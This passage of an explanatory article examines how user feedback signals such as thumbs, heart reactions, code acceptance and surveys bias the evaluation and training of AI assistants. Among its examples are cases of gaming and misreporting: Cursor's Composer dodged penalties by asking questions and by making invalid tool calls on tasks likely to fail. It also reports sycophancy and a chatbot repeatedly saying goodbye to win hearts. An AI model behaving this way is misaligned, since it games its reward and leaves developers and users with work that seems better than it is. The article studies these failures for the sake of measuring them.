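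If a company overrides these ratings, it replaces its users' judgement with its own. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant that substitutes its values for the user's can also disempower that user, even with good intentions. They point out that people often defer to others voluntarily and without harm, and that the high ratings for flagged conversations may reflect a lasting human wish to do so. Companies also have their own interests, and could defend almost any unpopular change by claiming that it is good for users in the long run.

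This objection is much weaker when the disagreement is about facts. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A company that corrects a false claim is therefore usually giving users what they asked for, even if it loses some thumbs-up. It has a much weaker claim to be acting on the user's behalf when its assistant decides who should apologise.

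Ratings also leave out other people the advice affects. The girlfriend in Stanford's example could not rate the advice. A company can therefore have good reasons to ignore a user's approval, but it should not describe protecting other people as serving the user's interests.

An assistant can sometimes avoid having to either flatter users or judge them. Cheng and colleagues found that the model that agreed with users was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. An assistant can include the other person's point of view and let users judge for themselves. They will then know more about the conflict when they rate the answer.

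### Evidence that could decide a case

For factual answers, the most direct evidence comes from having experts review a random sample of answers with a thumbs-up, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Suppose they check 400 answers from each version and find errors in 5% of the old version's and 11% of the new version's. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the new version also gets more thumbs-up, the team should not take its popularity as a sign of accuracy. To compare the versions' overall error rates, the team also needs samples of the unrated and thumbs-down answers.

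Expert checks are weaker for personal advice, because experts may disagree about what the user should do. The team should have at least two experts judge the same conversations separately. If they disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with users, their opinion is a poor reason to override users' ratings.

For a tool like the writing aid, later outcomes are more informative. The team can assign versions at random and measure something users themselves would care about, such as whether a client accepted the brief. Such effects are often small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *s* standard deviations, a team needs roughly

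16 / *s*²

people in each group. A difference of 0.2, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, requires 400 people per group. If half of them don't return for the follow-up, as happened in the Microsoft experiment, the team has to start with 800. It also has to check that the people who return are similar in both groups.

When the best answer depends on the user's own values, the team can ask the same people about the conversation again a week later. Any regret they report is useful evidence because users are still the ones judging the answer. The team should still compare regret between users randomly assigned to different versions, since some people regret a break-up whatever advice they received.

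Low regret does not show that an answer was accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that most Claude users who had acted on false beliefs confirmed by the assistant still held those beliefs. Experts need to check such cases.

Another test is to give people information they lack before they rate an answer. A random half of users could see a short note about an error in the answer or, if they asked about a conflict, about how the other person might see it. If these users give lower ratings than the rest, approval depended partly on what people did not know. Reading any note may make people more critical, so some of the other users should see an equally long note with nothing new in it.

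A team can also give users' answers a real consequence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, knowing that the researchers would act on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. This gives people a reason to answer carefully, and it separates wanting to use an assistant again from being polite about the last conversation. It still measures what people want, which may differ from what helps them.

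These tests can disagree, and a company may not have the time or the users to run them all. But if informed users still prefer the agreeable version, few regret it later, and neither expert checks nor later outcomes show harm to them or others, the company has no good grounds for overriding their ratings.

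## Listing the biases of a particular application

Few products have all the distortions described so far, and the same signal can mean different things in different products. People often send a thumbs-up in a messaging app just to acknowledge a friend's message, and they may do the same with a chatbot in that app. A thumbs-up on an answer about a spreadsheet formula more likely means that the formula seemed to work.

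Behaviour is just as ambiguous. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor engineers Heule and Katz, treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) mostly treats unrelated new requests in a log of chatbot conversations as neutral. Both choices are reasonable, because a developer usually needs one feature to work before starting the next, while someone who asked for a poem can ask for a recipe whether or not the poem was any good.

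### Five questions to ask

An audit should begin with the target quantity. The team then follows one output from the user's screen to the company's database and asks five questions:

1. Who sees the button? Some users may have a version of the app without it, and some outputs, such as error messages, may not have one.
2. At what moment do people use it? They may rate the first answer, the last one, or only the one that finally worked.
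3. What can they verify by then? A user can tell at once whether a poem rhymes but may need months to find out whether tax advice was right.
4. What do they gain by rating? A rating might bring a refund, better recommendations or another attempt, or it might just close a pop-up.
5. What else does the signal go with? It may rise and fall with the topic, the language, the length of the answer or the user's mood.

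The team can usually answer the first four by using the product for an afternoon and talking to a few users. To answer the fifth, the team must compute from logs how often positive and negative signals occur for each topic, language and position in the conversation.

Each answer should lead to a specific guess about which outputs would get more positive signals without being better. For example, "people rate at the end of a conversation" suggests that a response that says goodbye will get more thumbs-up than an equally good one that asks a question. The team can test that guess in its logs, and it also describes what a model trained on the signal would learn to do. If nobody can name such an output, the bias is probably not urgent.

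The team should also check how its software records answers that users don't rate. The software can count them as failures, count them as neutral or leave them out, and this choice can reverse the direction of a bias.

### An audit of Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's target was engagement, which it measured by how regularly and how much people used the chatbots. The researchers trained models to predict whether a user would respond to an answer by writing back within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or sending written feedback. They found four biases in these signals. Two concern the moment of rating, and two concern what else the signals correlate with. Asking the other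 three questions suggests a few more.

The first question is who and what gets into the data. A few popular characters could easily dominate it, so Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training. It also takes at least 10% of the samples from the first turn of a conversation.

Nie and colleagues found a timing bias in which users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. For example, a user might ask a character to plan a birthday party, answer its question about the number of guests, and give only the finished plan a thumbs-up. The question helped produce the plan, but every answer without a thumbs-up is labelled 0 in the training data, so the question gets the same label as a useless answer. The prediction models learned to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions, and a chatbot trained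 to score well on them would guess what the user wants and answer at length. The team could instead credit every answer that comes before a thumbs-up in the same conversation, but this would also reward any bad answers among them.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model that predicts thumbs-up can therefore learn to score friendly closing phrases highly, whatever came before them. Nie and colleagues compare this to the flattery problem that OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

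*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more evidence of this second bias, from heart reactions to Meta's general assistant. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages got a heart, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. When the researchers trained a model partly to win hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to as much as 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still writing.

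The ending bias can also distort simple counts. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 1% of final answers and 0.1% of earlier ones. If conversations have ten answers, 0.19% of all answers get a thumbs-up. If a new version makes people leave after five answers, the figure rises to 0.28%, although no answer has improved. The number of thumbs-up per 100 conversations falls from 1.9 to 1.4, so the new version looks better by the first measure and worse by the second. Comparing answers at the same point in conversations of similar length avoids most of this problem.

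The third question, about what users can verify, matters less here than for a spreadsheet formula, because people know whether they enjoyed a reply. Rating mainly gives them a polite way to end the chat, which helps explain the timing. Writing back within ten minutes isn't a polite gesture in the same way, but treating it as a sign of success misclassifies both users who write back to complain and users who leave satisfied.

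The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising the type of use without judging the answer. For example, role-play and image generation might each have 1,000 ratings, with 90% positive for role-play and 60% for images. A model that uses only the type would rank a random answer with a thumbs-up above a random one with a thumbs-down 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either type, it would be right only 50% of the time, so a team can detect the shortcut by testing its reward model separately on each type of use.

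The reward models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Someone who has been enjoying a chat may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and a model can predict that from the earlier messages alone. A team can test for this by replacing only the last answer with one that makes no sense in the conversation. If the predicted score hardly falls, it depends mostly on the user's mood.

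These last two shortcuts do little harm when a reward model only chooses between two answers to the same message, since both answers share the same type of use and history. They matter more when a company compares scores across conversations. Meta's method for building training data, for example, generates several answers to a message and keeps the best one only if it scores above a fixed threshold. A reward model that gives high scores to all romantic role-play would add more of it to the training data.

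Meta had a similar problem with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The model gave lower scores to longer conversations, so when the researchers picked the lowest-scoring messages as the "hard" ones, they over-represented role-play and romance fourfold.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for the strength of the four biases, so another company can't tell from their work which to fix first. The signals still had some value. In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the annotator-trained model about which chatbot version was better. Meta used these two models only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, partly because an earlier version had done very well with a reward model but failed to raise engagement.

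### Feedback in ordinary chat logs

Because so few people click a rating, researchers also look for feedback in users' next messages. This changes the answer to the fourth question, because the user is writing to the model and hopes to influence its next reply. Praise can get the model to continue, and a complaint can get it to try again.

Liu and colleagues compared two public logs. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, which were mostly about everyday tasks. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, whose users are mainly testing the models. In WildChat, requests that led to praise were better written on average than others, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to clear, difficult questions. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise were the worst written, and many came from the users mentioned earlier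 who praised a model while trying to get round its safety rules. In both logs, these requests were slightly more toxic than a random sample.

Peng and colleagues also used WildChat. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labeled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they found that some of the negative messages were complaints about correct refusals.

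| | Liu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | WildChat and LMSYS | WildChat |
| Messages with feedback | 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat, read by people | 18% of follow-ups, classified by a language model |
| Praise | Often follows improper requests in LMSYS | 1% of follow-ups |
| Refusals | Under 3% of answers, with no meaningful difference between praise, complaints and random messages | About 572 complaints about correct refusals, in a dataset of 186,000 labels |

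The large gap in the second row probably comes more from the definitions than from the users. Liu and colleagues count it as negative feedback when a user asks for information that the answer left out. When Peng and colleagues built their training data, they counted a related follow-up question as positive because they took it as a sign of interest. "Can you say more about the second point?" could fit either description. A team that mines its logs for feedback should have two people label the same 100 messages before it trusts any total.

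The refusal findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Refusals are too rare to explain most complaints, as Liu and colleagues conclude. But their comparison may also have missed a real difference because it relied on feedback detected automatically. On conversations they had labelled in full, their detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Errors like these make the groups look more alike than they are.

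A rare bias can still have a large effect on training. The 572 complaints about correct refusals were only 0.3% of the labels that Peng and colleagues used to train a reward model. They trained a second model without correcting those labels and tested both on pairs of answers.

| Share of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer | Labels corrected | Labels not corrected |
|---|---|---|
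| Sensitive request, refusal is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, helping is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The second model had apparently learned to prefer almost any answer that was not a refusal. The same shortcut produced its 97% on harmless requests, so that score is not a real improvement. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the score on sensitive requests also fell, to 68.3%, when the researchers left out an unrelated set of positive labels. Still, the drop to 28.5% is much larger, and the rise in the second row fits the explanation.

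Correcting the labels may not always work so well. Han and colleagues also found that their model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. They filtered these cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety score instead. Their model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, perhaps because users often can't tell them apart when they react.

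The first audit question matters for chat logs too. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many different users as the other. The models trained on data from more users did consistently better, so a team should count how many people provided its labels as well as how many labels it has.

### Acceptance, edits and deletions in coding tools

Developers rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they also give feedback when they accept, ignore, edit or delete a suggestion, or paste an error message into the chat. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests the next edit while a developer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Developers press Tab to accept a suggestion because they want the code, so politeness hardly affects what they accept. But they often accept code before running it, so acceptance mainly shows that a suggestion looked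 right.

The usual measure of a code assistant is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. GitHub Copilot originally aimed for the highest possible rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose one version offers 100 suggestions of 5 characters each, and developers accept half. Another offers 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and they accept 30%. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but it contributes 250 characters of code, while the second contributes 1,800.

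GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it can reward needlessly long code. GitHub saw a similar problem when reinforcement learning pushed an early version towards longer completions with too many comments.

The acceptance rate also depends on how often the tool makes a suggestion. GitHub published results for three releases of a feature that predicts a developer's next edit, each compared with the version it replaced. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives similar figures for a new Cursor Tab model. The last column of the table multiplies the other two changes to give the change in the number of accepted suggestions if both versions had the same opportunities to make suggestions.

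| | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In three of the four releases, acceptance rates rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Users probably still benefited, because unwanted suggestions interrupt their work. In November, developers also hid GitHub's suggestions 25.6% less often. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a tool makes better suggestions or withholds low-confidence ones. Some of GitHub's users found that the feature made suggestions too readily, while others asked for more.

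Cursor trained its Tab model to make this choice itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes suggestions only above that threshold. The company has to set the threshold by deciding how much interruption is worthwhile, which it can't learn from users' clicks.

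Recording rejections also requires a rule for when the user doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live feedback, counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit first. A long suggestion that takes 12 seconds to read is therefore counted as rejected before the developer finishes reading it. This rule probably favours suggestions that people can read quickly.

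Cursor's larger coding agent, Composer, became biased towards asking questions because of how it was rewarded. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer learned to put off risky edits this way, and would have edited less and less if Cursor had not changed the reward. Meta's prediction models had the opposite bias, because an answer without a thumbs-up got the lowest possible label, which made asking a question look like a failure.

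Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. This is selection bias caused by the model instead of the users. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

Because a developer may accept code and delete it a minute later, companies also check how much of it remains. Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed periods. Remaining in the code is a stricter test than being accepted at a glance, but some code may remain only because nobody read it. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in real sessions ended up in the version the user saved to the project's history. In "vibe coding"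 sessions, where users leave the coding to the agent, the share was 65.0%. *SWE-chat* notes that the agents may have written better code in those sessions or the users may have checked it less.

Developers may delete or edit an agent's code because they changed their mind about what to build, even if the agent did well. The results also depend on how long the team waits before checking the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the later changes to agent-written code. But the coding agent Devin tends to revise its own code soon after the project accepts it, so agents account for a larger share of the changes to Devin's code over shorter periods. A team that measures only the first few days may mistake an agent's own revisions for users' corrections. It should record who made each change and measure over more than one period.

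Since each of these signals has a different weakness, a team can learn more from several that agree. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes looking for consistent movement across several live measures instead of optimising one. If acceptance rises but users keep less of the code, the new suggestions may only look better. If both measures rise because users have stopped checking the code, neither will reveal the problem, so the team also needs to run tests on a sample of the code that users kept.

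### Six applications compared

The table gives a starting point for six kinds of product. The search row draws on the earlier evidence about position bias, the marketplace row on evidence about people who rate leniently to spare the person they are rating, and the tutoring row on evidence about benefits and harms that appear only after the rating.

| Application | Main signal | Main bias | Cheapest check |
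|---|---|---|---|
| Character chat | Emoji reactions, writing back | Reactions cluster at friendly endings | Compare reaction rates at the same point in conversations |
| General assistant | Thumbs, follow-up messages | Users reward compliance and punish correct refusals | Read 100 refusals that drew a reaction |
| Coding | Accepted and kept code | Short, obvious or unchecked code does well | Count accepted suggestions as well as the acceptance rate, and test a sample of kept code |
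| Search | Clicks | Top results get more clicks | Swap two results at random on a few pages |
| Marketplace | Star ratings | Buyers avoid harming sellers | Ask some buyers privately whether they would buy from the seller again |
| Tutoring | Helpfulness ratings | Students can't yet tell what they have learned | Give a short test without the assistant |

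## Choosing what to ask, whom and when

After an audit, a team knows which biases its current signals have. It can avoid some of them by changing what it asks, whom it asks and when.

### Rating formats

| Format | What the team learns | Effort for the user | Bias it can reduce | Bias it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Good or bad | One click | Different uses of the middle levels | People with mixed opinions stay silent or pick a side |
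| Stars | A level from 1 to 5 | One click, after choosing a level | Forced choices between good and bad | Inflation and personal habits |
| Labelled scale | A level with a stated meaning | Reading the labels | Inflation | Labels can differ in strength between languages |
| Two answers side by side | Which one is better | Reading both | Personal habits, since one person judges both | Position bias |
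| Free text | What went wrong | Writing | Guesses about the reason | Patient and articulate users count for more |
| List of reasons | Which listed fault applies | A second click | Vague complaints | Faults missing from the list go unreported |

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Product director Cameron Johnson explains in Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that many members had misunderstood the stars. On shopping sites, a star rating goes into a public average, but Netflix used its stars to choose recommendations for the person who gave them. Thumbs made this purpose clearer, and in tests the number of ratings rose by 200%. Samuelson (2017) reports in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* that the tests covered hundreds of thousands of users.

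Netflix had also noticed a large gap between what people rated highly and what they watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes a Netflix executive describing a viewer who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Those ratings may reflect quality fairly without being a good guide to what the viewer wants to watch tonight.

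Johnson gives no figures on whether the recommendations improved. Tripling the number of ratings doesn't make them more representative if they come from the same kinds of people. The simpler scale may also not explain the whole increase, because a thumbs-down removed a title from a member's homepage, which gave members a practical reason to click.

Thumbs may also reduce the effect of prejudice on ratings. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' summary of their 2025 article in *Nature*, describes a home-services platform that switched from stars to thumbs without announcing it. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that under the old system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. Ratings affected pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a gap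 in ratings or income.

A gap of 0.07 stars can arise if seven more of every 100 customers give four stars instead of five. With a choice of thumbs-up or thumbs-down, all seven would probably choose thumbs-up, and the gap would disappear even if their attitudes stayed the same. Thumbs would also hide small but real differences in quality. Murray, in an article for Rice University's business school, reports the researchers' reply that the platform had little detail to lose because 85% of customers already gave five stars. A team that needs to tell usable answers from excellent ones would lose more detail.

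Labels can recover some of that detail. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a randomised trial in which employers on an online labour market rated workers with stars or with one of six sets of phrases. According to Stanford Engineering, one set ran from "terrible" to "best possible!", and another compared the worker with the employer's expectations. Employers gave 80.6% of workers the top star rating, but less than 36% the top phrase. The phrases also predicted better than the stars which workers an employer would hire again, which an equal drop in everyone's ratings would not explain.

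Labelled scales may inflate too once the answers have consequences for the worker, as the freelance marketplace's private scores did after they became public. For a chat assistant, labels can describe results instead of degrees of praise, for example "solved it", "solved it after I made changes", "didn't solve it" and "can't tell yet", which is there so that people don't have to guess.

Google PAIR advises that answer options should usually cover every useful opinion without overlapping. Its example is thumbs up and thumbs down, which leave out "meh" because that answer gives a team little to act on. When a team wants more detail, PAIR recommends options that match how users judge their experience. Leaving out "meh" makes sense for choosing the next song, but it works poorly for estimating what share of users an assistant satisfied, because people with mixed opinions have to pick a side or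 say nothing.

If a form asks for both a rating and a comment, their order can affect the rating. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment* (2026) reports experiments in which people who rated a service before writing about it gave higher ratings to good service and lower ratings to bad service than people who wrote first. The effect was stronger for products bought for pleasure than for practical ones. Writing first seems to make people think more, but it probably also makes more of them abandon the form. Either order can work, but a team that switches can't compare the new ratings with the old ones.

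### Why written feedback is often too vague to use

Free text could tell a team what went wrong, but users rarely write enough. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". The researchers, most of them at Adobe, interviewed 16 people to find out why. Eleven regularly used chat assistants for complex work such as coding or research, and the other five mostly for things like clothing recommendations and general questions.

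The researchers compared what people described with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are to stay relevant, be truthful, be clear and give the right amount of information. They identified four barriers, and in each one a failure by the assistant makes the user's feedback worse:

- Common ground: the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new chat instead of correcting it.
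- Verifiability: the assistant invents facts or sources, and checking them takes so much effort that the user skips it.
- Communication: the assistant doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- Informativeness: the assistant does too little or too much, and the user just repeats the request.

Some of the less experienced users did not know they could correct the assistant. When people give up for this reason, the log contains an abandoned conversation and no complaint. A team can look for some of these cases by searching for new chats that open with nearly the same request.

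Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side and ask the model to explain its answer. They could also get advice on a message before sending it, or open a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

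| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that named a specific change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback with clear wording | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. The software added the highlighted passages to users' messages, which may account for some of the extra length. Participants found it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but they did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

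The participants came from technology companies and universities. They tried all the tools at once, so the experiment can't show which one helped. It also can't show whether the gains would last. In interviews, participants said commenting on highlighted passages made it easier to be specific. That is probably the safest tool to copy, because users still choose their own words. A panel in which the model helps people phrase criticism of that same model could soften the criticism.

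### An open button or a random invitation

A team can put a feedback button next to every answer or invite users to rate particular conversations. Microsoft recommends the button when people can judge outputs one at a time. It recommends invitations when the team needs feedback on specific features or from specific groups, or when a permanent button would be impractical or dangerous.

With a rating button, users decide which conversations get rated. If the company instead chooses conversations at random before anyone has reacted and invites those users to rate them, a user's mood can't affect which conversations it asks about, but it can still affect who answers.

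In the earlier example with 10,000 conversations, 80% were good but only 50% of the rated ones were, because users rated bad conversations four times as often. If the company sends random invitations instead, and users answer for 30% of the good conversations and 40% of the bad ones, 75% of the rated conversations are good. The error shrinks from 30 points to 5 because the two response rates are much closer. Random invitations don't guarantee similar response rates, so the team has to work on the response rate.

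Getting a larger share of invited people to answer narrows the range in which the true share of satisfied users could lie, but sending more invitations at the same response rate does not. Let *r* be the share of invited people who answer and *p* the share of answers that are positive. The true share of satisfied users among those invited is *r*·*p* if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, and *r*·*p* + (1 − *r*) if they were all satisfied. Suppose a team gets 1,000 answers, 75% of them positive. Apart from sampling error, the true share is between 15% and 95% if the team invited 5,000 people, and between 60% and 80% if it invited 1,250.

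The way a company sends survey invitations can reintroduce the bias that the invitations are supposed to remove. If the question appears only after the fifth answer, users with shorter conversations never see it. If it appears only when a task finishes successfully, the survey leaves out the failures. Microsoft lists badly chosen samples, overly frequent questions and bad timing among the common pitfalls, and suggests asking groups of users in rotation. The team should select conversations for the survey when they start and, if a user leaves before the question appears, show it on their next visit.

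Large platforms have used surveys to find out whether people think their time was well spent, which viewing time alone can't show. In 2021 YouTube described a survey in which people rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five, and uses a model to predict the ratings of people who did not answer. If those people differ from the ones who answered in ways the model can't detect, the predictions will carry over the survey's selection bias. As the Netflix example shows, people may value a documentary more than the films they keep choosing, so the team has to decide whether to measure what people value or what they choose.

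A company that runs a survey should still keep its feedback button. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a survey with 1,070 answers has only about a 10% chance of including even one such case.

### Paying people to answer

Fradkin and Holtz analysed an experiment in which Airbnb tried to raise its response rate by rewarding guests for reviews. The experiment ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews yet. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review.

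The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If the coupon added reviews without changing the others, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. About 49% of them were five-star reviews, compared with 63% of the reviews written without a coupon. Most of the rest were three or four stars, so the coupon drew reviews from many of the guests with moderate opinions who usually don't write one.

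The coupon did not make the reviews representative. Guests who responded to it tended to have taken shorter and cheaper trips, probably because $25 matters more to people on a budget. Even with the coupon, 63% of guests wrote no review, and they complained to Airbnb more often than those who did. Stays reviewed by the coupon group were also worse than other stays given the same number of stars. The coupon therefore may have added measurement error even though it reduced selection bias, perhaps because some guests felt they owed the host or Airbnb a positive review.

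The extra reviews did not increase nights booked or the hosts' revenue. This is weak evidence about their value to a team that studies its own product. Airbnb showed a listing's average only after three ratings and rounded it to the nearest half star, so one more rating could hardly change what later guests saw. Most listings also soon got reviews from other guests.

Google PAIR warns that paying for feedback can attract a particular subset of users, lower the quality of the feedback and weaken people's other reasons for giving it. A team that pays should offer the same small amount for any answer, including "I don't know", and check whether people who respond use the product differently from those who don't. The team can also encourage feedback by telling users what it will change. In one of Google PAIR's examples, a running app thanks the user and promises that the next route won't include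 hills. But this kind of promise can also distort answers, because someone who liked today's hills might still ask for a flat route tomorrow.

### Now, at the end or next week

Asking right after an answer records the user's reaction to that answer while they still remember it. But it interrupts their work, and they have had little time to check anything. Asking at the end covers the whole conversation, but software can't easily tell when a conversation has ended, and people who left in frustration may not see the question. Users also give approval for a friendly ending itself, as Meta found with its character chatbots.

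Users who are asked later can report what happened. The ratings in the experiment with Microsoft's writing aid came too early to reflect the aid's effect on the next brief. The best delay depends on the task. A user can test a spreadsheet formula within minutes but may not hear back about a job application for two weeks.

Waiting to ask also means that people forget details and fewer of them reply. A delayed question should therefore be about something easy to remember, such as "Did you use the formula?" and then "Did it give the right result?" It also needs the options "I haven't used it" and "I don't remember". Without them, some people will guess and others will close the form, and both groups probably include many users who got a useless answer from the assistant.

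### Consent and stored conversations

A company that wants to ask about a conversation a week later has to keep a record of who had it. It usually needs the text as well to find out why an answer failed. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for a rating and for the transcript separately. A short survey records only the user's rating of the session. A second question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, and the software uploads it only if the user selects "Yes". Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and does not use them or the survey answers to train models.

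The second question protects users but creates another selection bias, because people with confidential projects will often refuse. A team with this design can compare the ratings of people who shared a transcript with those of people who didn't. If 85% of the first group and 70% of the second were satisfied, the shared transcripts contain too few failures.

Users can also turn the Claude Code survey off or change how often it appears. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data never see the transcript question. Companies should offer such choices, but their survey results will then describe only the users who still receive the survey. They should report what share of all use those users account for.

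Deletion rules limit how long a team can wait before asking users about a conversation. Anthropic's standard retention period for business users of Claude Code is 30 days. Under a similar rule, a team that asked about a conversation after six weeks could no longer read it. The team could keep a few facts instead, such as the topic and the model version, if users have agreed.

Sensitive topics need more care. An email that asks "Did the advice about your divorce help?" could reveal the conversation to anyone who sees the inbox, so the topic should appear only after the user logs in. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes surveys in which administrators ask staff how they use Claude. These surveys are unavailable to organisations with a set-up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators see aggregated answers, but in a team of three even an average could reveal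 who was unhappy.

### A plan with numbers

The spreadsheet assistant could use the following plan:

1. When a conversation about a formula begins, the software selects it with a chance of 1 in 200 and records the model version, the language and the probability of selection.
2. At the end of the conversation, or on the next visit, it asks whether the formula did what the user needed.
3. After a week, it asks the same people again.
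4. The team picks a random tenth of the people who did not answer and makes more effort to reach them, for example with a personal reminder and a small credit.

For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number of answers needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the true share of users who would say yes. The team doesn't know *p*, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 1,070 answers. If *p* is really 90%, about 380 are enough. The formula treats the answers as independent, so the team should count at most one per person or allow for repeated answers. The margin also covers only the luck of the draw. It says nothing about people who refused to answer, which is why the plan includes the fourth step.

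If the team sends invitations in 1 of every 200 conversations and a quarter of the invited users answer, it needs about 4,280 invitations, or 856,000 conversations, to get 1,070 answers. If only half of those who answered reply again a week later, it needs twice as many conversations to get 1,070 people with both answers. A smaller product can send invitations in 1 of every 20 conversations instead, which reduces the total needed for both answers to about 171,000. At 1 in 200, someone with 100 conversations a month would get an invitation about once every two months.

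Asking the same people twice measures changes in opinion more precisely than asking two separate groups. The table gives invented results for 1,070 people who answered both times.

| | Yes after a week | No after a week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at first | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| No at first | 40 | 230 | 270 |
| Total | 740 | 330 | 1,070 |

Approval fell from 74.8% to 69.2%, a drop of 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. Asking a separate group of 1,070 people each time would have raised the margin to about 3.8 points. The 100 people who changed from yes to no are also the best people to ask for a reason, since many have probably found a fault they missed at first.

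The first question may influence the second answer, because some people like to be consistent and others check a formula only because someone asked about it. To measure this, the team can ask another random group just once, after a week. If their answers match the second answers of the people it asked twice, the first question probably had little effect.

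## Correcting estimates of quality

A random survey is the most direct way to estimate quality, but most teams also have months of thumbs ratings that they didn't collect at random. A team can often correct the average of these ratings by giving some ratings more weight than others. How well this works depends on what the team knows about the users who did not rate.

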